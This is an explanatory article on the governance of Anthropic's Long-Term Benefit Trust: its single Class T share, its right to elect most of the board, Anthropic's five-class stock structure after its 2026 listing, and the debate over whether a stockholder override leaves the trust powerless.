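# Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust: an overseer without a financial stake

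## The trust and the problem it was created to solve

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a legal body that can choose most of the directors of Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models. Anthropic created it in 2023 under Delaware law. It is a purpose trust, which means that its trustees, five at most, must use their powers for a stated aim rather than look after assets for particular people, as the trustees of an ordinary trust do. That aim, which the company shares, is to balance investors' returns with the interests of everyone the company affects and with the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

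The trust's single share in Anthropic carries votes for directors but no claim on profits. When the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke became a trustee in July, Anthropic (2026) said that the trustees "hold no equity in Anthropic". So the people who pick most of the board own nothing whose value depends on the company's success. This arrangement is rare, and people who study companies disagree about whether it is wise.

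A trustee who will not profit when the company releases a risky model early has one less reason to allow it. Anthropic made a similar argument in the filing for its stock-market listing. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes a passage in which the company wrote that it had designed the trust to minimise the trustees' exposure to its financial performance, so that they would be independent enough to judge whether it was striking the right balance.

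In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, however, the Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) describe what they call the standard critique, that such trustees will do too little because nobody rewards them for pursuing the mission, while founders, investors and employees with stock all press for profit. Fried and Reiter accept that this may happen, but their own worry is that people who answer to no investor may also do too much, and damage both the company and its mission. Giving the trustees stock would not obviously help, since stock pays off when the company's value rises, and nobody has a comparable way to pay a person for keeping humanity safe.

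A blunter complaint concerns leverage, an overseer's practical ability to make a company do what it otherwise would not. Fried and Reiter cite the scholars Ronit Levine Schnur and Moran Ofir, who think directors with a public-interest mandate have largely symbolic influence because they typically have neither shareholders nor money behind them.

### How stockholders control a company

In an ordinary company, investors buy shares. Each share normally carries a vote and a claim on whatever the company earns or sells for, so an investor with a tenth of the shares casts a tenth of the votes and bears a tenth of any loss. Stockholders use their votes to elect a board of directors. The board picks, supervises and can dismiss the chief executive, whose team hires and manages everyone else. Stockholders who dislike a decision can replace the directors, who can replace the chief executive, but they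 cannot simply reverse the decision themselves.

In the September 2023 post that introduced the trust, Anthropic listed the ways this arrangement makes directors answer to stockholders. Stockholders elect directors and may remove them. They can also sue directors who breach their fiduciary duties, the legal obligations of care and loyalty that directors owe to the company and its owners. Companies often pay directors partly in shares, which gives them a personal reason to want a higher share price. Lawyers disagree about how far directors may favour customers or the public anyway. Anthropic did not address that dispute, because it needed only the point that all the key mechanisms push directors towards the stockholders' financial interests.

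Legal power over a chief executive can fail in practice. On 17 November 2023 the directors of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. By Fried and Reiter's count, some 700 of its 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Stokel-Walker (2026) recalled in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that four days after the dismissal Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him were on their way out. Those directors controlled OpenAI through a nonprofit and did not answer to investors, which makes the episode a natural comparison for Anthropic's trust. It was not the reason for the trust, which Anthropic had announced two months earlier.

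### What a public benefit corporation adds

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance profit, the interests of the people its conduct affects, and a public purpose stated in its charter. The charter, or certificate of incorporation, also sets out the company's share classes and their rights. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, used Elon Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter to explain to Ortutay how such a company differs from an ordinary one. Musk offered far more than Twitter's advisers thought it was worth, so in Gadinis's view its directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they distrusted him with a public forum. If Twitter had been a public benefit corporation, its directors might have had to consider more than the price. Few public benefit corporations trade on a stock exchange. Two that do, the eyewear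 seller Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller than Anthropic.

The form's demands on directors are less clear than its name suggests. According to *PBCs and the Pursuit of Corporate Good* (2022), directors are "allowed, or even required" to consider more than stockholder value. Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* states that the board "shall" run the company in a way that balances the three interests, but it doesn't specify how much weight each should get. A director's decision meets the standard if it is informed, disinterested and not so bad that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. Owning the company's stock does not by itself count as a conflict of interest, so a director with a fortune in shares can still qualify as disinterested. A board could probably meet this test whether it ranked profit or safety first in every hard case. Fried and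 Reiter read Anthropic's position similarly, arguing that its directors never have to ignore investors and could always put them first.

The directors owe no duty to the people whom the public purpose is supposed to benefit, and only stockholders with a large enough holding can sue over how directors balance the competing interests. The company must write a progress report at least every two years, but it goes only to stockholders unless the charter or bylaws require the company to publish it. Stockholders also elect the board by default. Anthropic therefore complained in 2023 that the corporate form was not enough, because it allowed directors to weigh the public interest without making them accountable to the public or giving them a reason to weigh it.

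### Anthropic's reasons for adding a trust

Anthropic based its argument on externalities, which are costs or benefits that a deal has for people who took no part in it. Factory smoke, for example, harms neighbours who never agreed to it. Customers, workers and suppliers can protect themselves to some extent by bargaining with a company, but the general public has no contract with it and cannot charge it for harm. Anthropic therefore concluded that ordinary corporate governance serves the public worse as externalities grow. It thought AI's externalities might be larger than any before, including economic disruption, threats to humanity, and enormous gains in health and safety. Laws and social norms restrain other industries with large externalities, but Anthropic thought they had yet to catch up with AI, so it turned to its own governance in the meantime.

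Anthropic expected the trust to matter in rare decisions with extreme stakes, not in ordinary business. It held that public benefit and commercial success usually go together, because safety research needs frontier models and frontier models need revenue. But the two could conflict if, for example, the company's leaders had to decide whether to take the time to check a new model for catastrophic risks, or to secure it against a hostile state, when a rival may reach the market first. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, was more sceptical but made a similar point when she told Ortutay that the real test comes if the public benefit becomes costly. The trust would have little to do if the two aims never conflicted, so years without a conflict are weak evidence that it works.

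To address this problem, Anthropic added what it called "a different kind of stockholder". Directors respond to whoever can elect and remove them, so Anthropic gave that power over most of the board to a trust with no financial stake in the company. A majority of directors would answer to the trust as well as to investors, and would have a reason to use the latitude the law already gave them.

Morley, Berger and Simmerman, lawyers who helped draft the arrangement, explained its origins in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* in October 2023. They wrote that the founders thought AI might soon become immensely powerful, that outside laws did not yet restrain the companies building it, and that Anthropic could lead on safety only if it also led on technology and sales. The founders wanted a structure that would commit the company to safety and still let investors profit, and the lawyers described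 the result as "a kind of modest experiment". Anthropic also called it an experiment and said it was not ready to hold the trust up as an example for others. Because these statements come from the company and its own counsel, they are good evidence of what the designers intended but not of how the trust would perform.

Anthropic wrote a forerunner of the trust, the Long-Term Benefit Committee, into the documents for an early fundraising round in 2021. Before the committee was due to elect its first director in 2023, Anthropic looked for weaknesses in the legal structure. It then phased in the trust's power over the board, partly so that it could correct mistakes, and let sufficiently large majorities of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. In *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), Fried said that Anthropic was free to choose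 any structure, whereas OpenAI had to work within the constraints of its start as a nonprofit. He added that Anthropic's structure was still untested, and that even a trust that works as intended may slow decisions in a fast-moving business.

### Votes and economic rights

The trust is a stockholder even though it cannot make money from its share. This is possible because a company can separate the votes that a share normally carries from its economic rights, which are the claim on dividends, sale proceeds and growth in value. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) shows this separation in the company's own stock. The Class A shares that the public can buy have one vote each. Class N shares, which mainly belong to business partners, carry the same economic rights but no vote, except where the law requires one. At the offering price of $83, a partner with 1,000 Class N shares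 had a stake in Anthropic worth $83,000 but no vote on who sat on its board.

The trust's Class T share elects directors but pays nothing, either in dividends or if the company is wound up. It originally carried some economic rights, which Morley and colleagues described in 2023 as "limited", with a very small financial claim. In its 2026 filing, Anthropic stated that the share had no economic rights.

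Someone who holds a share without economic rights can still have a financial stake in the company through other stock. Anthropic's seven co-founders hold, through a company of their own, a Class F share that carries 50.1% of the general stockholder vote and, like the Trust's share, no economic rights. But each of them also appeared to own a little under 2% of Anthropic's equity in early 2026, according to a press estimate that Fried and Reiter cite. Unlike the co-founders, the trustees have no other Anthropic stock.

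The main alternative is a foundation that owns part of the company it oversees. The OpenAI Foundation, for example, owns about 26% of OpenAI. Such a foundation has wealth to spend on its mission and a large investment to protect, and both rise and fall with the company's value.

### Timeline

- June 2023: Anthropic's new governance arrangements take effect, by Fried and Reiter's dating, with a charter change that creates the Class T stock.
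- 19 September 2023: Anthropic announces the trust and names its first five trustees.
- 1 June 2026: Anthropic confidentially submits draft listing documents to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American market regulator.
- 26 October 2026: Anthropic files its registration statement publicly, with the new share structure.
- 19 November 2026: Trading begins on the Nasdaq exchange under the symbol ANT, a day after Anthropic (2026) announced the price of $83 a share.
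- 20 November 2026: The offering closes. Anthropic (2026) reported a total of 1.127 billion shares, worth about $93.5 billion at the offering price.

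## The Class T share and the right to elect most of the board

Nearly all of the trust's formal power comes from one share of stock. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November, the trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove the Class T directors", who make up a majority of the board's authorised members. They may not always be a majority of the sitting directors, since seats can fall empty, and "generally" leaves room for exceptions to the trust's authority.

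### What the share lets the trust do

The main right attached to Class T stock is to elect directors to the Class T seats. Only Class T stock carries a vote on those seats, and the trust holds all of it. The co-founders' 50.1% of the general vote therefore has no effect on those elections, and buying every Anthropic share on the Nasdaq would not give anyone a vote in them.

For the same reason, the number of Class T shares makes no difference to the trust's power as long as it holds all of them. The trust used to hold 1,000. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, a reverse split on 17 September 2026, which exchanged many shares for fewer, left it with one.

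The trust can also remove the directors it elects. In a dispute this is probably more useful than the power to elect them, because the trustees can act after seeing how a director votes instead of having to predict how she will behave. They cannot remove other directors, including Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president and chair of the board, whose seats the trust does not fill.

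When a Class T director leaves, the trust chooses the successor, but the seat can stay empty for months. Jay Kreps, a software executive who held one of the trust's seats, resigned in May 2026. His seat was still empty on 7 October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong about the charter then in force. The writer thought the trust "should really get on filling that vacant seat". *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation*, a 2024 post on the same forum, reported that the trust had not yet elected a replacement for another director who had left.

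That pre-listing charter also required Anthropic to notify the trust before certain actions, such as, according to loops, the transfer of a sufficiently capable AI model or of a majority of the company's shares. Both would be hard to undo, because whoever receives a copy of a model can run it without Anthropic's help, and whoever receives most of the shares may want to change the company. The notice requirement did not let the trust block these actions. The trust could use the warning only to press its directors or replace them, which loops presumes is what the drafters intended, and a few days' warning would leave little time for either.

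On matters that stockholders decide together, the Class T share has no vote. The trust takes no part in electing the other directors, and if the board puts a merger to the general vote, the trust cannot vote against it as a stockholder. It did have one real veto under the pre-listing charter, over its own share: nobody could convert Class T stock into ordinary stock without the trust's consent. (Large majorities of stockholders have other ways to change the trust.)

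The share has also lost the small economic rights that Morley and colleagues described. The change is financially trivial, and any proceeds would have belonged to the trust, not the trustees. But now the trust itself, like the trustees, gains nothing when Anthropic's value rises.

### From one seat to four

The trust could elect one director at first and gained the right to elect a majority in steps. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the 2023 post announcing the arrangement, explains that the company created the Class T stock at the close of its Series C funding round that year. The number of directors the trust could elect would then grow as Anthropic reached time and funding milestones, and would in any event become a majority within four years.

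Linking seats to funding was sensible because new investors' money, which would normally add to the pressure for returns, also brought the trust closer to its majority. The dates guaranteed that the trust would reach that majority even if fundraising stalled. In the same amendment, Anthropic created a new board seat for a director whom Series C and later investors would elect.

The four-year deadline, counted from the middle of 2023, was the middle of 2027. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), which is based on the final prospectus, dates the trust's right to elect four of seven directors to February 2026, so Anthropic met the deadline more than a year early.

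The trust filled its seats more slowly than it acquired them. In 2024, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, another LessWrong post, listed four directors: the two Amodeis, Yasmin Razavi and Kreps. Only Kreps held one of the trust's seats. The trust's choices first outnumbered the other directors in April 2026, when Anthropic announced the appointment of Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. He joined Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft; and Kreps. Kreps resigned the following month, so after nearly three years of phasing in, the trust's directors had been a majority of the sitting board for only weeks. They had not regained that majority by early October.

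### Five classes of stock

When Anthropic listed, it made the Class T share part of a structure with five classes of common stock. Three of the five pay nothing and exist only to distribute votes.

| Class | Votes | Economic rights | Holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | One per share; all Class A shares together have 49.9% of the general vote | Full | Public investors, the co-founders and other ordinary stockholders |
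| N | None, except where the law requires one | Same as Class A | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google; also Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund |
| E | Only on certain limited matters | None | Employees other than the co-founders |
| F (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote, which elects every director the trust does not | None | A company owned by the seven co-founders |
| T (one share) | Elects and removes the Class T directors; no general vote | None | The trust |

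The F and T shares carry votes in different elections for directors. The co-founders' company has a majority in one kind of election and the trust has the only vote in another, and together they choose every director. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, warns against adding their powers together as though they were percentages of the same vote.

If the Class A shares have *A* votes in total, the Class F share has (0.501 ÷ 0.499) × *A* votes, or about 1.004 for each Class A vote. With ten billion Class A shares, it would carry about 10.04 billion votes. If Anthropic issued another ten billion, that figure would double, so issuing new stock cannot dilute it. The co-founders also own Class A shares, about 240 million each according to Lichtenberg, so when they agree, their combined share of the general vote is somewhat above 50.1%. Anthropic told prospective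 investors that Class A holders would generally be unable to affect the outcome of any vote "regardless of how they vote".

A majority of the co-founders still at the company decides how to cast the Class F votes, so four must agree if all seven remain. If there is no majority, the Class F votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes. For example, if Class A holders split 60 to 40 on a resolution, the Class F votes would too, leaving the result unchanged. The Class F share disappears once fewer than three co-founders have been at the company for 90 days, while the Class T share has no expiry date.

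Special voting stock for founders is common. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter's count that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Anthropic went further than most in separating votes from financial stakes. By Lichtenberg's account, a co-founder could give away 98% of his shares and keep his say over the controlling vote, and each co-founder has pledged to give away 80%. The co-founders' votes, like the trust's, are therefore far out of proportion to their investment, but the co-founders would still have fortunes in the company after keeping their pledges.

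Class N shares also deny Amazon and Google a vote on Anthropic's directors, though together the two own more than a quarter of the company. Zinner puts Amazon's holding at 14.6% of the stock after the offering and Google's at 13.4%. The seven firms that bought $26 billion of stock privately alongside the offering, including Google, Microsoft and the chip maker Nvidia, also received Class N shares. Several of them supply Anthropic with chips or computing capacity under contracts that give them other rights, such as over when Anthropic can draw on promised financing. Zinner cautions that these rights do not show that any supplier has used them to press Anthropic. If one did, it would be acting as a supplier or lender, and the trust's share would give the trust no direct way to respond.

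The listing also changed who elects the directors that the trust does not. Before it, holders of common stock elected two directors, the Amodeis, and investors with voting preferred stock, whose interests partly differed from theirs, elected a third, Razavi. Now the general vote elects all three, and the Class F share alone carries a majority of that vote. The co-founders therefore in effect control all three seats, including the one that Anthropic created in 2023 to represent investors, though they can choose to keep an investor in it.

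Anthropic has told investors that it counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, meaning that one holder or group has more than half of the votes for directors. Nasdaq exempts such companies from its usual requirement that most directors be independent. Whether most of Anthropic's directors are independent will therefore depend largely on whom the trust picks.

### The arithmetic of seven seats

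Before the listing, outside readers disagreed about which directors the trust had chosen. Some counted Daniela Amodei among them. Anthropic had not said who appointed Liddell, so loops had to work out by elimination that the trust had chosen him. By that reckoning, the Class T directors in October were Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan, Kreps's old seat was empty, and both Amodeis were on the stockholders' side. Zinner's account of the final prospectus fits this, with four seats for the trust and three for the general vote.

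On a full board, four Class T directors who vote together outvote the three directors whom the co-founders elect. If one of the four sides with those three, the trust's side loses four to three.

If one Class T seat is empty, the board has three Class T directors and three directors in the stockholders' seats. Under the charter that loops examined, the chief executive breaks a tie, provided that he is a director and has no conflict of interest in the matter. Dario Amodei is the chief executive and holds one of the stockholders' seats, so the stockholders' side would win a straight split between the two groups. The same would happen if all four Class T seats were full but one of those directors had to sit out a vote because of a conflict. One Class T seat was empty from May until at least October 2026, while Anthropic was preparing its listing, though nothing suggests that the board actually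 divided along these lines. A vacancy among the stockholders' seats would leave the Class T directors with a majority of four to two.

The tie-break rule comes from the charter in force before the listing, which loops expected Anthropic to amend again just before the offering closed. If the company dropped the rule, a tied motion would ordinarily fail, which would favor whichever group wanted no change. The trust's directors could then block a proposal that needed the board's approval, but they could not pass one of their own.

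If the Class T directors wanted to dismiss the chief executive, they would have the votes with all four of their seats full. If one seat were empty and the board split three to three, he could hardly break a tie about his own job, so the motion would fail. If his conflict of interest also kept him out of the initial vote, the motion would pass three to two. Even if dismissed, he would remain a director, because his seat depends on the general vote, which he and his fellow co-founders control.

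According to Zinner, the final prospectus lets the trust elect four directors, "with an additional approval requirement for one seat". How much this matters depends on how freely the other party can withhold its approval. The requirement may be a formality, but if it works as a veto, the trust can elect a majority of the board only with the other party's cooperation. It can be sure of only three of the seven seats, and a prolonged disagreement over the fourth would produce the same three-three board as a resignation. loops had suspected some restriction of this sort. The pre-listing charter refers to a Voting Agreement to which the trust appears to be a party, and loops pointed out that this agreement, then unpublished, might bind the trust to choose directors in certain ways.

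The trust's directors have more power in one respect than they would have had under earlier versions of the charter. According to loops, those versions required certain matters, listed in a confidential agreement, to be approved by either 61% of the directors or the preferred investors' director. On a board of seven, 61% means five people, so the trust's four directors could not have approved such a matter alone, and the two Amodeis and the investors' director could together have blocked it. The version that loops read in October no longer had this rule.

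### From a trustee's wish to a company decision

Anthropic designed the trust for situations where, for example, a new model is nearly ready, a rival is about to release its own, and one trustee believes Anthropic should spend another two months testing for catastrophic risks.

She must first know about the plan. The two examples of advance notice that loops mentions are the transfer of a model and the transfer of most of the shares. Neither is an ordinary product release, so she may depend on what directors and executives choose to tell her. She must then persuade her fellow trustees. The trust has room for five but had four when Anthropic filed its final prospectus, so a vote could have split evenly. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote after giving notice to a committee of Anthropic's board. Zinner does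 not describe the committee as having a vote. This arrangement protects the trustees from the company, but it also means that a trustee who presses an unpopular view needs her colleagues' goodwill every year.

If the trustees agree with her, they can say so, since giving advice is part of their role. When the trust appointed the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar as a trustee, Anthropic described the trust's work as choosing directors and "advising the Board and leadership" on AI's benefits and risks. But executives can disregard the trustees' advice.

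The trustees' influence depends mainly on the four Class T directors, and this is where it is weakest. A director owes her legal duties to Anthropic and its stockholders, not to the trustees who elected her. If she concluded from the evidence that the model was safe enough to release, she would be entitled to vote for release even if the trustees disagreed. A director who voted for delay only because the trustees told her to would be in a weak legal position, because she would not have exercised her own judgment.

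The trustees could remove her and elect someone else, but that takes time. The trust left Kreps's seat open for more than four months, about twice as long as the delay at issue in this example. The threat of removal also may not deter the sort of person the trust tends to appoint. Narasimhan already runs one of the world's largest drug companies and would presumably be fine without a seat at Anthropic. The trust therefore influences its directors mostly through its original choice of whom to elect. Trustees who want a cautious board need to elect cautious people well before a crisis, and they have to judge how those people will behave under pressure that none of them has yet faced.

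If all four directors vote for delay, the board can instruct the company to wait, but executives and staff still have to carry out the instruction. Popular AI notes that these employees decide how to build, train, release and price Claude. They also write most of what the board reads. If the board asks whether a model has passed its tests, people who report to the chief executive will usually provide the answer. If managers openly refuse an instruction, the directors' last resort is to dismiss them, which OpenAI's board tried in 2023 with poor results.

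The trust may still influence the company's decisions. Many directors would rather avoid a fight with the people who elected them, and executives who expect to lose a board vote may never call for one. Such influence leaves few traces, so it is hard to show whether the trust has it. But the trust's formal power is to choose directors, and everything after that depends on what those directors decide.

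### Whether the trust can block a decision

Press accounts have often described the trust as having more power than the right to elect most of the board. Theo Francis of the *Wall Street Journal* wrote that it has the authority to fill the board and block important decisions, in an article Bilanz published in German as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026). A day earlier, Kahn's *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (2026) had described the trust in its headline as one that "controls" Anthropic's board. Anthropic publicly filed its registration statement a few days later. Popular AI reports that the company expressly denied in the filing that the trust or its trustees have authority over day-to-day management or setting strategy.

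These statements conflict less than they seem to. The claim that "the trust can block a decision" is wrong if it means that the trustees can vote to forbid Anthropic to do something. The Class T share gives them no such power, apart from the old charter's veto over converting the share itself. If the trustees could forbid the transfer of a powerful model, the drafters would have had little reason to give them only a right to notice of it. The claim is correct if it means that four directors elected by the trust can vote a proposal down, provided that they agree to do so and the proposal comes before the board. Most decisions about Claude will never come before the board. Trustees do not review the model's refusals or its content filters, and directors seldom would either.

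Anthropic's denial, which concerns the trustees' legal authority, appears to be accurate but needs a similar qualification. A company's board can set its strategy, and the trust elects most of Anthropic's board. The trust therefore has a bearing on strategy, even though the trustees do not sign off on each new model.

Francis had some excuse for being imprecise, because he wrote before the public filing, when, as he complained, the rules governing the trust were secret. Two weeks earlier, loops had made the same complaint about the Trust Agreement and the Voting Agreement. Outsiders could not then rule out that one of those documents granted a further right of consent.

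Unlike the headline writers, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the co-founders will largely run Anthropic for as long as they hold the Class F share. He also concludes that they and the employees can together overrule the trust, and that the trust will run the company once enough co-founders have left. The first claim is plausible, but the Class F share is only part of the reason, since by itself it elects a minority of the board. The co-founders' control also depends on two of them being the chief executive and the president, and on the difficulty of getting four outside directors to unite against them.

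His prediction about the trust seems too strong. When the Class F share lapses, the three general seats will pass to the holders of Class A stock, who will mostly be ordinary investors interested in returns. The trust will still have four seats and no authority over management. The other three directors may be less united, and a hired chief executive may be easier to replace than a founder, but the trust will need its own four directors to vote together, as it does now.

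## Who can overrule or rewrite the trust

Stockholders cannot vote out the trust's directors, but a large enough majority may be able to change the trust itself. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it described a "failsafe" that let stockholders alter the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority would grow as the trust gained seats on the board. Anthropic did not say how large that majority was at any stage, and outsiders began to ask whether the trust had any real power.

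### Why the trust has an override

The trustees choose their own successors without an outside vote. If most of them became careless or took up a cause unrelated to AI, and no one could override the trust, Anthropic could be left indefinitely with directors they had chosen. Morley and colleagues presented the stockholder vote as protection against such trustees. Of the three ways to amend the arrangement, it was the only one that did not require the trustees' agreement.

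An override probably also made the trust easier to sell to investors, because Anthropic was asking them for billions of dollars while promising control of most board seats to people with no financial stake in the company. The rising threshold also suited the trust's experimental nature. Stockholders could correct a drafting mistake fairly easily while the trust elected a single director, but once it elected a majority they would need much wider agreement, so they could not simply cancel the trust the first time it cost them money.

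Stockholders have the most reason to override the trust in the conflicts Anthropic created it to address. The protection it offers therefore depends on how many stockholders must agree to an override and which of them can vote.

### The argument that the trust may be powerless

Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracked AI companies' safety commitments on his website AI Lab Watch, took up this problem in 2024. In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, he argued that Anthropic had never publicly shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. His argument has roughly five premises:

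1. Stockholders can change or abolish the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.
2. Anthropic has not disclosed how large a majority this takes.
3. A few investors who care mainly about profit may hold enough stock to reach it.
4. Trustees who know this may avoid upsetting stockholders, so the override can work without anyone using it.
5. Publishing the Trust Agreement, or just the percentages, would cost Anthropic little, so its silence suggests that the terms would look bad.

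Stein-Perlman concluded that the public evidence was "consistent with the Trust being quite subordinate to stockholders". He stopped short of claiming that the trust is powerless, and his title includes the word "maybe". He objected to the secrecy, not to an override as such. He thought some other group might reasonably have power over the trust in case it collapsed or did something illegitimate, or simply to satisfy investors. If Anthropic would not publish the agreement, he suggested, it could at least let an auditor read it and report an impression.

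He also thought the drafters could have left the trust weak by accident. They were trying to let a handful of people act against others with enormous sums at risk, which is hard to arrange even for someone who sincerely wants to.

New information soon cast doubt on the third premise. Amazon and Google were the obvious investors to worry about, but Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, said in 2024 that neither owned voting shares, so neither would count towards a majority for rewriting the trust's rules. The same was true of the holders of Series B stock, much of which the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX had originally bought. At about the same time, a press report gave a timetable for the trust's seats: two of five in July 2024 and three of five that November. Stein-Perlman accepted that the timetable settled his worry about the milestones, but he still wanted to know which investors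 could vote and whether that might change.

One reader of Stein-Perlman's post argued that Amazon and Google must have some way to stop the trust from pausing the company for months or years, since they would hardly have invested billions otherwise. The investments don't prove this, because an investor may accept a real chance of losing everything if the expected return is high enough, and may also think a pause is unlikely. Another reader pointed out that Anthropic's safety policy entitled the trust to regular reports on how the company was carrying it out. Stein-Perlman welcomed the reports but thought they would not help trustees whose powers stockholders could cancel.

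Nobody had a good reply to the fourth premise. A vote that never takes place can still deter trustees, and outsiders would see only that the trustees had done nothing controversial. But the threshold matters here too, because a vote that needs almost every stockholder's support should deter trustees much less than one that needs two-thirds.

### The percentages in the charter

The Trust Agreement was secret in 2024, but Delaware gives copies of companies' charters to anyone who asks. Stein-Perlman obtained Anthropic's charter and its earlier versions, and published the relevant parts in *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation*. Once the trust's powers had fully phased in, the charter set two alternative thresholds for changing the trust's position.

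One option counted votes by class. It required at least 50% of the Series A preferred stock (which Anthropic had sold to its earliest investors), at least 75% of the other voting preferred stock, and a large majority of the founders' own voting stock. The other option required at least 85% of all the votes that stockholders could cast on general matters, excluding the trust's. Neither option counted non-voting preferred stock, and this supports what Israel said about Amazon and Google.

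Under *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation*, one trigger for the last phase-in was a board finding that the company had raised $6 billion in total. Press reports put the total at $13.7 billion by November 2024, so Anthropic had probably passed $6 billion well before then.

Stein-Perlman thought that if these were the "sufficiently large supermajorities" Anthropic had meant, its description was "odd and misleading". Under the class-by-class route, ordinary employees who held common stock had no say, and the founders and main investors could together change the trust even if everyone else voted against it. Readers of Anthropic's 2023 post would probably have imagined something more like the 85% route.

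Investors, however, could not easily have acted without the founders. The class-by-class route needed the founders' votes. On the 85% route, anyone with more than 15% of the votes could block a change, and the seven co-founders together may well have had that much because much of the other stock had no vote. Before the listing, the trust was therefore more at risk from investors and founders acting together than from investors alone.

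Even these percentages may not be the ones that apply to the failsafe. In the version of the charter in force in October 2026, loops found nothing that would let other stockholders override the trust. Converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required large majorities of several classes, but it also required the trust's consent, so the majorities were an additional protection for the share. From this, loops concluded that a failsafe that worked without the trustees must be in the Trust Agreement, as Stein-Perlman had suspected in 2024.

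The charters confirmed that the founders and large investors had special weight in decisions about the trust, and showed that Amazon and Google could not simply vote it away. The size of the failsafe majority remained unknown because Anthropic had still not published the document that set it.

### What Anthropic has published

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed its registration statement with 33 exhibits, including the trust agreement, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Companies that sell shares to the public in the United States have to file their important governing documents, so the agreement became public after two years of unsuccessful requests.

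| Document | What it governs | Status after the filing |
|---|---|---|
| Charter and bylaws | Share classes, voting rights and board procedure | Public, as Exhibits 3.1 to 3.5 |
| Trust Agreement | The trustees' duties, and how the trust can change or end | Public, in Exhibits 99.1 and 99.2 with the founders' agreement |
| Founders' agreement | The company through which the co-founders hold the Class F share | Public, in the same two exhibits |
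| Investors' rights agreement | Contractual rights of the pre-listing investors | Public, among Exhibits 4.1 to 4.7 |
| Stockholders' agreement | Arrangements between Anthropic and certain stockholders | Public, among Exhibits 10.1 to 10.14 |
| Voting Agreement | Possibly how the trust must choose some directors | Not in Rijo's list under that name |

Rijo did find heavy redactions, but the examples he gave were commercial: chip prices, revenue targets and the like.

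It remains unclear whether the Voting Agreement restricts the trust's choice of directors, as loops thought it might. Private companies' voting agreements usually end when the company goes public, so this one may no longer matter. But one of the trust's four seats still carries an additional approval requirement, and knowing where that requirement came from would help in judging how independent the trust's choices are.

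Publication also bears on Stein-Perlman's fifth premise. He was right that Anthropic could survive publishing the agreement, since it then completed one of the largest share sales in history. But this does not show that the company had been hiding weak terms, because private companies rarely publish investor agreements, even when the terms are not embarrassing. His inference from silence was always the weakest part of his case. His complaint about secrecy is stronger, because for three years Anthropic cited the trust as evidence of its good intentions while withholding the document that would have let anyone check.

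### Whose votes count after the listing

When Anthropic listed, it changed who holds most of the votes as well as the rules. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company had asked shareholders to approve special stock that gives the co-founders a majority of the general vote. Anthropic justified this in the filing by calling the co-founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report.

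The Class F share does not affect the election of the trust's directors, but it could greatly affect any override that stockholders decide by a general vote. If Class F votes count towards an override, the co-founders begin with 50.1% of the general vote. To reach a threshold of a fraction *t* of that vote, they would need (*t* − 0.501) ÷ 0.499 of the Class A votes. A two-thirds threshold would require about 33% of the Class A votes, a 75% threshold about 50%, and an 85% threshold about 70%. Nobody could reach a threshold above 49.9% without the co-founders.

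These thresholds are illustrations. The current ones are in the Trust Agreement and the new charter. The old percentages do not carry over automatically, because two of them referred to classes of preferred stock, which the listed company has replaced with five classes of common stock. Whatever the current thresholds are, if the Class F share's votes count, the co-founders can veto any override by general vote, and they need less help from other stockholders to pass one than anyone else would.

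A threshold of 85% would still be hard to reach. Seventy per cent of all Class A votes is much more than 70% of the votes cast, because many small investors never vote. The co-founders could count on their own Class A shares and a few others. Rijo reports that two charities that own Anthropic stock have given Dario Amodei irrevocable proxies, which let him cast their votes and cannot be withdrawn. Amazon's and Google's Class N shares would normally not count, but Anthropic stated in its filing that such shares generally become Class A stock, and so gain votes, when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer.

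Class E stock gives employees a separate say on a few matters, but the co-founders cannot hold it. Popular AI calls these matters "specified protections", which suggests that Anthropic wanted employees to have a say before anyone weakened its safeguards. According to Rijo, an employee who goes to work for a competitor loses the stock.

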